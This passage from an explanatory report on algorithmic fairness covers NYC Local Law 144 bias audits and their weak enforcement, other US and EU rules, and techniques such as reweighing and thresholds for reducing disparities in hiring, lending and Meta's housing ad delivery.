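In the pymetrics study, this correction cut the number of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82, of which only about four should be false alarms. The 54 positions no longer flagged may still be unfair. In one simulation in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), a test combined with the same correction found only 47% of the groups whose disparity truly exceeded the allowed level. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter as much to a regulator deciding which employers to investigate further.

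If an auditor searches the data for a badly treated group and then tests that group on the same data, no statistical correction works properly. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) suggests splitting the records, using one part to find subgroups that may be treated badly and the other to test them.

### When the objective is the problem

Ragnedda and Ruiu object that an audit can be technically sound and still approve a system with a bad objective. For example, an auditor who accepted cost as the right target would have approved the algorithm that passed over sicker Black patients. They call this "bias laundering", and it can happen without anyone intending it. An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and an auditor's approval then gives that choice undeserved authority.

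The first pymetrics audit had some of this weakness. The auditors openly stated that they had accepted the company's fairness standard and had not examined whether the games measured anything relevant to the job. A client who heard only that pymetrics had passed could easily have missed those limits. Bana says in Smith's interview that buyers tend to take such a result at face value.

Ragnedda and Ruiu want every important audit to cover who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. Auditors can check much of this in practice, for example by asking the operator which other targets it considered and why it chose this one. They can also compare the scores with a separate measure of the real goal, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with patients' health. In hiring, that means finding out how rejected applicants would have performed.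 Bana advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do, although this helps only if the employer judges their work fairly.

An audit that compares only error rates can miss differences in how much harm the errors do. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants in each of two groups. If members of one group typically clear their names in two weeks, while members of the other take three months because they have less access to documents or advice, the same error rate does much more damage to the second group. An auditor could measure those delays and test the appeals process by following a sample of complaints from start to finish.

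A broader audit would be slower and its conclusions less definite. Wilson and colleagues attribute much of their audit's success to documented company practices that outsiders could check objectively. No comparable test can determine whether a hospital should give priority to the sickest patients or to those whose care would save the most money. An auditor can show that cost is a poor stand-in for illness and how many people are disadvantaged as a result, but has no special authority to decide the programme's purpose. Ragnedda and Ruiu also want affected communities to influence a system's objectives before it is deployed. An audit of a system already in use can only report afterwards that this did not happen.

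## Have legally required audits worked?

The hiring audits in the previous section were voluntary, but New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have their automated hiring tools audited every year since July 2023. It was the first law in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), so it is the main test of whether such a requirement works. Nobody has shown that it reduced discrimination. Few employers have published an audit, and the city has rarely enforced the law. Even if every employer complied, many of the audits would reveal little about how a particular employer treats its applicants.

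### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must calculate the tool's impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

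The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The theory was that publishing the results would be enough, because applicants could avoid employers with bad results and employers would then demand fairer tools.

Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a model's CV score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, therefore needs an audit. Another employer that uses the same model but gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each does not. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool is covered, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

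Applicants who learn about a tool may not be able to avoid it either. *Null Compliance* points out that employers don't have to offer a different selection process unless another law requires it, for example for a disabled applicant. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out, but applicants can only request a different process.

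### How many employers publish audits?

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* reports 18 confirmed audit reports and 13 confirmed notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell students, so other parts of the job market may differ. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

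These counts do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer may have published no audit because it does not use a covered tool, because it decided that the law does not apply to it, or because it is hiding a bad result. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

Some employers seem to have responded by no longer using the tools. One told the researchers that it had stopped using them for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes others that did the same even though the city was not enforcing the law. Applicants benefit only if the people who replace the tool screen more fairly than it did, and the law does not require audits of human screening.

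An employer with bad results also has a financial reason to hide them. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. They also said many tools on the market, possibly most, violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, so the published audits probably show better results than audits as a whole.

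In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the increase from the earlier, smaller collection comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit can report 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their 14 combinations. If each ratio had the 2.3% chance of being below 0.8 that the earlier figures imply, and the ratios were independent, about 42% of audits would have at least one. All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

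### What the city did about it

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible, relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. (They work for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out these audits.)

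The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted its results. One company could have several of these potential violations, so the number of companies involved may be lower than 17. All 32 had published an audit, so they are a poor sample for finding employers that ignored the law altogether.

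It is unclear whether the department could have investigated without a complaint. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives it no power to open investigations proactively, but the Comptroller found that the department was allowed to enforce the law proactively and rarely did. The department blamed limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak defense, because applicants often can't tell whether a covered tool was used on them, and most of those who called the helpline would have failed to lodge a complaint.

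The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised to handle complaints better and review published audits more closely. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, to research why it received so few complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

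The department became more aggressive in 2026, though mostly in other areas, under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had previously run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) listed actions against delivery platforms and employment agencies that had charged illegal fees, but none under Local Law 144. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. By November the department had more money and staff and a new research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The city now has more capacity to enforce Local Law 144 but has not yet established a record of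 doing so.

### What better enforcement would not fix

Better enforcement could get more employers to publish audits and fill in missing details. In 86% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. But the law allows many of the weaknesses they describe.

The law lets auditors pool data across jobs and across employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions. Pooling can also hide disparities in individual jobs, as it did in the pymetrics data. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, and readers could not tell how much of the data came from each company.

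The prescribed measure can also fail to reflect how an employer uses a tool. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever threshold the employer applies. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 140 of them are men, it selects 14% of the men and 6% of the women, so the impact ratio for its decisions is 0.43.

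When there is too little real data, auditors may use "test data", which the law barely defines. About 16% of the audit reports used it. In one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores put roughly half of every group above the median, so an audit like this would give any tool a ratio close to 1.

Many more of the audits (83%) lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditors left those people out of the ratios. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not report their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published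 audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would fall to 28%.

The law also does little to reveal drift. The researchers found 2024 successors to 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some successors seemed to reuse data from the same period as the first audit, and few audits identified the version of the tool. Some employers posted each new report at the old web address, which erased the previous one. An outsider who noticed a change in a ratio could not tell whether the tool, the applicants or the auditor's method had caused it.

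Some companies nonetheless drew sweeping conclusions from their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

### Other laws mostly avoid audits

Few lawmakers have copied New York's requirement for an independent audit. The main alternatives rely on notices, companies' own checks or liability for discrimination.

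| Law | Independent bias audit? | Main approach to bias | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, every year | Published impact ratios | In force since July 2023 |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | No | Bans uses of AI with a discriminatory effect | In force since January 2026 |
| Connecticut, SB5 | No | Notices, with testing as evidence in court | Hiring rules start in October 2027 |
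| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No | Drops the impact assessments in the 2024 act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Generally not for hiring or credit | Checks and monitoring by the developer | Start in December 2027 |

Illinois goes further than New York in one respect by making it illegal for employers to use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect. It also bans the use of zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Employers must tell employees when they use AI, but the state has postponed the rules on how to do so (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

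Connecticut's law doesn't require bias testing, but courts may consider such testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to look for problems. In New York, an employer that publishes a bad ratio gets no protection from lawsuits for doing so. However, Connecticut employers can still choose not to test, and if they do test, applicants may never see the results.

Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies that use AI for important decisions to assess its impact every year, including the risk of discrimination. The companies could have done these assessments without an independent auditor. Since SB 26-189 drops the requirement, there will be little evidence from Colorado on whether such assessments work.

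The EU AI Act puts most of the responsibility on the developer. For "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take steps to prevent them. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life after sale. If a system keeps learning in use, Article 15 also requires its developer to limit the risk that biased outputs become the inputs for later decisions. Continuous monitoring could catch drift that a yearly audit misses, but developers of hiring and credit systems normally certify their own compliance.

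Lawmakers postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The act does not specify which measure of fairness to use or how large a gap is acceptable. European standards bodies are working on a standard for managing bias, prEN 18283, which was still a draft in December 2026. If the European Commission adopts the final version as a reference for the act, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

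### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In the United States, much of the pressure to measure fairness gaps comes from the disparate impact doctrine. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to abandon the doctrine as far as the law allows. In June 2026, the Justice Department went further and concluded that the hiring guidelines are unconstitutional.

The retreat affects hiring and credit differently. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Rejected applicants can therefore still sue, although they are less likely to get help from a federal agency. The main lending discrimination statute does not explicitly mention disparate impact, and lenders faced such claims largely because of the statute's implementing regulation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that basis in a 2026 rule, which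 opponents sued to challenge in October. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act because the Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015.

With less federal enforcement, private lawsuits matter more. In Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer hands over part of the screening to the vendor's software. In May 2025 the court allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The court did not find in either decision that the software discriminates, and *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026)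 still described the case in October 2026 as a test of vendors' liability.

Mobley's lawsuit addresses two of the main gaps in Local Law 144. The law puts duties on employers but not on the vendors that build and maintain the tools, and an employer can comply fully without learning whether its tool discriminates by age. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over records that it would never publish. But lawsuits are slow (Mobley first sued in 2023, before the New York law took effect), and applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to sue.

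### Should governments require audits?

The best argument for requiring audits is that voluntary ones leave out the companies with the most to hide. Local Law 144 has produced public data on tools that outsiders would otherwise know almost nothing about, even if many of the figures are of poor quality.

Cost is a reasonable objection, especially for small employers that rent their software and have little data. New York reduces the cost by letting employers share an audit, but sharing also makes many of the audits uninformative. It would make more sense to make vendors responsible for the audits, since they hold the data, and to require separate results for each employer and type of job. *Null Compliance* notes that a city has limited power over vendors based elsewhere, so this is probably a task for states or national governments.

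Critics also object that "fair" is too vague to enforce. New York avoided the problem by prescribing a formula, while the EU has so far left the choice of measure open. A formula is easier to check, but a company can satisfy it without treating people fairly. Leaving the choice open lets companies suit the measure to each use, but they can also pick the one that makes them look best. A regulator could reduce both problems by requiring a few basic figures from every company, including the selection rate at the threshold the employer uses, and asking for an explanation of any large gap between groups.

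The executive order makes a different objection, that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to balance their hiring by race to avoid lawsuits. Employers do have this incentive. In the hiring example from the first section, the model had an impact ratio of 0.76 only because fewer applicants from group B were qualified. The employer could reach 0.8 by selecting 20 more people from that group, whether or not they could do the job. This would be much cheaper than a study to prove its selection method is valid.

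But the law does not require employers to do this. They can justify the gap instead, and the 1991 statute forbids adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. The objection is stronger against a rule like New York's, which requires employers to publish the ratio but not their justification for the gap. It is a good argument for publishing evidence of validity alongside the ratio, but a weaker one for not measuring the gap, because an employer that doesn't measure it won't notice when a useless requirement keeps qualified people out.

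Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require a central public archive of audits, a standard format, and version numbers for the tools. These changes would let researchers follow a tool from year to year. To find out whether audits reduce discrimination, a government would also need figures from before the requirement began or from similar employers the law does not cover, and New York collected neither.

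## How is a model changed to reduce a disparity?

An audit can show that a model treats groups unequally, but reducing the disparity requires a change to the model or to how people use it. These changes range in size from moving the threshold that turns scores into decisions, which leaves the model itself unchanged, to withdrawing the system.

| Change | What the operator needs | What it can move |
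|---|---|---|
| New thresholds | Scores, plus each person's group if thresholds differ by group | Selection rates or error rates |
| Recalibration | Recent outcomes for each group, or a good estimate of base rates | Calibration, and selection rates if the threshold stays put |
| Reweighted data | Training records with group membership, and the ability to retrain | Mainly selection rates |
| Constrained training | The same, plus control over the training objective | Whichever measure the developer penalises |
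| New inputs | Information that predicts better for the badly served group | Error rates and calibration |
| New target | A better record of the real goal | Who ranks highest |
| Withdrawal | Another way to make the decisions | Everything, for better or worse |

An employer that rents its screening software usually can't retrain it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* notes that vendors retrain on their own schedules and that some systems return only predictions. The employer can still adjust the output or stop using the tool.

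### Thresholds and recalibration

Moving one threshold for everybody can change an impact ratio without anyone using group membership. In the earlier example of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the ratio was 0.43 when the employer interviewed the 200 highest scorers. If the employer interviewed everyone above the median, the ratio would be 1.0, but that would take 800 more interviews.

Separate thresholds give more control but require choosing between fairness measures. The hiring model from the first section selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B, with equal error rates. To select 50% of group B too, the employer would have to lower that group's threshold until 120 more people passed. Only 60 of the unselected people in group B are qualified, so at least half of the extra 120 would be unqualified, raising the group's false positive rate from 20% to at least 29%.

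Matching both error rates often requires randomness. If no single threshold gives group A the right rates, the software might combine two, applying a threshold of 60 to a random 70% of the group and 50 to the rest. An applicant who scores 55 then has a 30% chance of passing, which would be hard to explain to them.

Recalibration corrects the probabilities instead. Asiaee and Aryan propose a method for use after base rates change but before new outcomes arrive. It first estimates each group's new base rate from the model's own output. If a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, and now selects 38% of group B, the base rate must be (38 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 30%. The method then corrects each score:

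new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate).

If group B's base rate was 50% at launch, a score of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 63%. A score of 60% becomes 39%, so a bank that lends above 50% would now refuse an applicant with that score. Because recalibration has widened the gap in selection rates, the last step of the method sets new thresholds to bring those rates back together.

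The method assumes that people with a given true outcome still have the same mix of input features. It would fail in the earlier example, where a new licensing rule cut the number of qualified applicants. The model kept selecting 50% of group B, so the method would estimate a base rate of 50% when the true rate was 30%.

### Where post-processing helped and where it harmed

Post-processing means changing scores or thresholds after the model has produced its output. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested one version, the ThresholdOptimizer in the open-source Fairlearn toolkit, which looks for thresholds for each group that equalise either selection rates or error rates. The evaluation covered eight domains, including criminal justice, lending and education, with two or three models in each. These are the results when the software tried to equalise selection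 rates:

| Gap in selection rates beforehand | Models tested | Gap shrank | Gap grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 7 to 9 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The clearest successes came from models that predict whether law students will pass the bar exam. In one, the gap between racial groups fell from 35 points to 3. But two of the eight domains use this same law school data. If they are counted as one, the successes among models with large gaps number six out of 11 or seven out of 12, depending on which domain is dropped.

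Most of the failures in the top row were measurement failures. Four were in criminal justice and income prediction, where the gap was the difference between the highest and lowest groups, even if those groups were very small. The criminal justice test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded, the gap narrowed for all six models in those two domains. The fifth failure was a random forest used to predict student results. This type of model can almost memorise its training records. The gap rose from 24 points to 36 when thresholds were chosen on those records, but fell below one point when they were chosen on records held back from training.

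The evaluation also concludes that correcting a nearly fair model can create the harm it is meant to prevent. Its main example is agricultural lending, where the gap for one model grew from 0.9 points to 3.1. This is thin evidence, because a gap that starts near zero has little room to fall, and the groups were types of business, such as partnerships and corporations. The software also changed the goal by choosing thresholds that gave equal weight to catching defaulters and clearing reliable borrowers. The share of borrowers it predicted would default rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. The ratio between partnerships and corporations moved closer to 1, from 0.65 to 1.04.

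In one study, a consumer lending model at first flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. A correction brought that ratio to 0.97, but the model then flagged about 40% of every income group, up from under 4%, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. The correction combined a new training goal with a fairness constraint. The study did not test the goal without the constraint, so its results don't show how much of the increase in flagging, or of any change in accuracy, the constraint caused. Even so, a lender that monitored only the ratio would have recorded a success while flagging far more low-income borrowers than before.

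### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing changes how much each training record counts, and leaves the records themselves alone. Kamiran and Calders proposed it in 2012. Each record gets the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated. The bottom is the actual share. Suppose a company has records on 500 people from each group, with positive labels for 300 in group A and 150 in group B. Half of the people are in group A and 45% of all labels are positive, so the weight for group A's positives is 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.3, or 0.75.

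| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 300 | 0.75 | 225 |
| Group A, negative | 200 | 1.375 | 275 |
| Group B, positive | 150 | 1.5 | 225 |
| Group B, negative | 350 | 0.79 | 275 |

After weighting, 45% of each group is positive, and group membership no longer helps to predict the label.

The weights can also remove a proxy's predictive value. In the earlier example of a company with prejudiced managers, the hiring rate was 46% for applicants from the north of the city and 34% for those from the south, only because most of group A lived in the north. If the company reweighs those records, the rate becomes 40% in both districts, and the district no longer helps a model predict who was hired. Real data are rarely this simple, and a proxy may still be predictive in combination with other inputs.

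Reweighing can correct the data or distort it, depending on why the labels differ between groups. If 30% of group B really are qualified, reweighing raises the figure in the records to 45%, and a model that can tell the groups apart will overestimate group B's chances. If prejudice produced the labels, the weights correct the totals but not the individual records, so qualified people whom managers rejected still count as negatives. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a warning from Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalise base rates, a method closely related to reweighing. The usual measures suggested parity between the groups, but data from an audit study of hiring still showed a disparity of about 10%.

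### Putting the gap into the training objective

Ordinary training searches for the model with the lowest average loss, a number that grows as predictions get further from the true outcomes. Constrained training makes the search pay attention to a fairness gap as well. One simple version minimises

average loss + λ × (average score in group A − average score in group B)².

The second term is the penalty. Squaring the gap makes it count equally in either direction and penalizes large gaps much more than small ones. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 0.20, and another has a loss of 0.41 and a gap of 0.05. The first model has the lower total when λ is zero, but the second does once λ passes about 0.27. At 0.5, for example, the totals are 0.420 and 0.411. The right value of λ isn't known in advance,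 so developers train models at several values and compare the results. A developer who cares about true positive rates can compare average scores among qualified people only.

The penalty uses average scores instead of selection rates because training adjusts the model in small steps. A tiny change to one score seldom changes a decision, so selection rates provide almost no information about which way to adjust the model. However, equal average scores can still produce unequal selection rates. If half of group A scores 90% and half scores 10%, while everyone in group B scores 50%, the average scores are equal and the penalty is zero. At a threshold of 60%, the model still selects half of group A and nobody from group B.

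Zhang and colleagues introduced another kind of penalty in 2018. They trained a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's output, and penalised the first model whenever the prediction was right.

### Looking for an equally accurate, fairer model

A developer may be able to reduce a disparity without losing accuracy. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, half of them qualified, and two models each make 400 mistakes in total. The first model wrongly selects 150 people and wrongly rejects 50 in group A, but wrongly selects 50 and wrongly rejects 150 in group B. It selects 600 people from group A and 400 from group B, for an impact ratio of 0.67, which would fail the four-fifths rule. The second model makes 100 mistakes of each kind in each group, so it selects 500 people from both and would pass with the same accuracy.

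Developers can train many models with different inputs, settings or random starting points, then choose one with a smaller disparity from those that predict about equally well. US lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative. Under disparate impact doctrine, an employer that can justify its selection method may still lose a lawsuit if a rejected applicant shows that another method would have met the employer's needs as well with a smaller disparity.

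It is hard to predict how much a search for alternative models will reduce a disparity. In the eight-domain evaluation, three types of model trained on the same law school data all had gaps of 33 or 34 points before any correction, so switching between them would have made almost no difference. On the criminal justice data, excluding very small groups, the gap was 20 points for the random forest and 36 and 39 for the other two, although the random forest was not the most accurate of the three. These comparisons cover only a few standard models, whereas a serious search would try hundreds. Cook County's property tax reform is more encouraging, because Liu found that accuracy and fairness improved together in Chicago, where the old system was poor at both.

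A search can also find a model that only looks fairer. Suppose a developer trains 50 models, all with a true gap of 10 points, and tests them on 400 people from each group. Chance typically moves each measured gap by about 3.5 points. If those errors were independent, the lowest of the 50 measured gaps would average about 2 points. The developer would pick that model, but its gap in use would still be 10 points. Models tested on the same people tend to make related errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. The remedy is to choose the model on one set of records and test it on another, as when auditors search for badly treated subgroups.

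Even a fresh set of records describes the past, so a model that does well on it may still produce a disparity after launch. The search that pymetrics ran before launch did not prevent adverse impact in dozens of positions. More positions might have shown adverse impact without the search, but no comparison shows how many. Nor can a developer prove that a search is complete, because a fairer model may exist among those it never tried.

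### New inputs, a new target or withdrawal

If every model trained on the available data has a large gap, the developer may need different data. In Chicago, the old assessment system represented location with coarse neighbourhood averages, and Liu attributes part of the improvement to finer geographic data. Errors fell most for the cheapest and most expensive homes, and in neighbourhoods with very high or very low minority shares, where the averages had caused the largest errors. Richer data can also introduce new proxies, so the developer has to measure the gaps again.

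Giving a model a new prediction target is a bigger change than adjusting its thresholds or weights, because it alters what the system is for. The health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness needed a new target, since neither adjustment would have identified the sickest patients.

Meta modified, and later withdrew from housing advertising, a tool that found Facebook users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. Under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, it changed the tool for housing advertisements and renamed it Special Ad Audience. An outside audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues found that demographic bias persisted. In 2022 Meta agreed with the US government to stop using the tool for housing advertisements.

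Withdrawing a model removes its disparity, but the decisions must then be made some other way, which may also produce a disparity. A 2024 settlement over SafeRent's tenant screening, which Liu cites, addressed this risk by requiring a third party to validate any new screening score before use.

### Meta's housing advertisements

The same 2022 agreement led to an unusually well-documented correction, which was applied to live decisions and had to meet numerical targets. The government alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected traits to decide who saw housing advertisements. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a civil penalty of $115,054 (the maximum available) and promised to build the Variance Reduction System. The agreement would last four years if the two sides agreed on targets, which they did in January 2023.

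The system compares the people who see an advertisement with the eligible audience, meaning users who fit the advertiser's criteria and saw any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. It weights each person by the number of advertisements they saw, so heavy users count for more. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's shares of the two audiences. If the eligible audience is 50% women and 60% of the showings go to women, the variance is (10 + 10) / 2, or 10%. Meta takes sex from users' profiles, estimates race from surnames and postal areas, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

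When the variance is too high, the system changes the advertiser's bids. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how. Meta's advertising auctions rank the entries by

bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score.

The system multiplies the advertiser's bid. Suppose an advertiser bids $5 for a click on a housing advertisement, the user has a 2% chance of clicking, and quality adds one cent. The total is 11 cents, which loses to a rival's 12 cents. If the system raises the bid by a fifth, to $6, the total becomes 13 cents and the housing advertisement wins. The part of the software that chooses the change receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, but not the user's sex or race. It predicts whether a higher or lower bid will shrink the gap.

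The targets set the share of housing advertisements that had to stay within a given variance, and they rose in steps during 2023. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports these results for advertisements shown more than 1,000 times:

| | Target | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
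| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and paid with the government's consent, recalculated these figures from totals that Meta supplied. It had no user-level data, so it tested the method on artificial records. In those tests, the results were sensitive to the minimum confidence required to count an estimate of someone's race.

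Imana and colleagues ran a more independent test by buying 36 pairs of advertisements, with the system on for one copy in each pair and off for the other. Meta can reject housing advertisements that are not labelled as housing, so the researchers advertised other things, such as golf and a hair product, and labelled one copy as housing to turn the system on. Without the system, racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs that measured it. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the corrected advertisements, which may make those advertisements look closer to the baseline than they were. However, the drop in variance was too consistent for that choice alone to explain it.

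The corrected copies reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost advertisers 12% more per 1,000 people reached. In some pairs, both groups saw less of the advertisement. Since 2023, Meta has also voluntarily applied the system to job and credit advertisements, where it seemed weaker. The audience for the hair advertisement was 60% to 65% Black with no correction, 55% to 60% when it was labelled as a job or credit advertisement, and about 44% when it was labelled as housing. That comparison is based on one advertisement and three audiences.

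The targets left room for evasion. They count showings instead of people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as equal. They also give small campaigns the same weight as large ones. Using public data on about 33,000 political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that a platform allowed to miss the target for 19% of advertisements could leave 79% of all showings uncorrected by exempting the largest campaigns. They did not find that Meta had done so. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system does nothing about disability, national origin or combinations of traits.

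Court oversight ended in June 2026, when the settlement's four-year term expired, as did Meta's duty under the settlement to meet the targets and pay a reviewer. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta. The government's public reporting had become less frequent well before the term ended. In January 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's page *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* still showed January 2025 as its last update.

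A simpler correction may have worked better. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes how an advertiser could run a separate campaign for each group and adjust the budget split until the overall audience had the desired mix. In tests by Imana and colleagues, this method reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. But Meta forbids advertisers to target housing, job or credit advertisements by age or sex, as Austin (2023) explains in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*. The rule is meant to stop advertisers from excluding people, but it also prevents them from running separate campaigns by age or sex, which would be the most transparent way to reach every group.

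### May a correction use protected traits?

US law most restricts corrections that use a person's group when a decision is made. An employer that used ThresholdOptimizer to give each racial group its own threshold would probably violate the 1991 ban on different cut-offs by race or sex, even if it meant only to remove a disparity. Credit law similarly forbids lenders to treat applicants differently by race or sex.

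Reweighing and constrained training are harder to classify because the developer uses protected traits to build the model, but the finished model may not use them. Defenders argue that every applicant then faces the same formula, and that changing only an applicant's recorded race would not change their score. They add that an employer can't choose the procedure with the smaller adverse impact unless someone compares the effects by group. Opponents reply that the developer chose the weights or the penalty because of race, and that some applicants will lose places they would have won under the uncorrected model.

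Both sides can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates did better than Black candidates. The Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Correcting a model looks more like designing a test if it happens before launch, and more like throwing out the results if applicants have already received their scores.

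Hiding the trait from the finished model does not make the correction neutral in practice. In the divided city example, a model trained with a penalty could close the gap by adding points for living in the south. That would help the members of group A who live there and do nothing for the members of group B in the north. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that Meta's system, if it succeeds, has the same end effect as using demographic traits directly. Liu cites research on pricing algorithms in which simply banning protected traits could leave the disparity in place, while requiring equal results need not.

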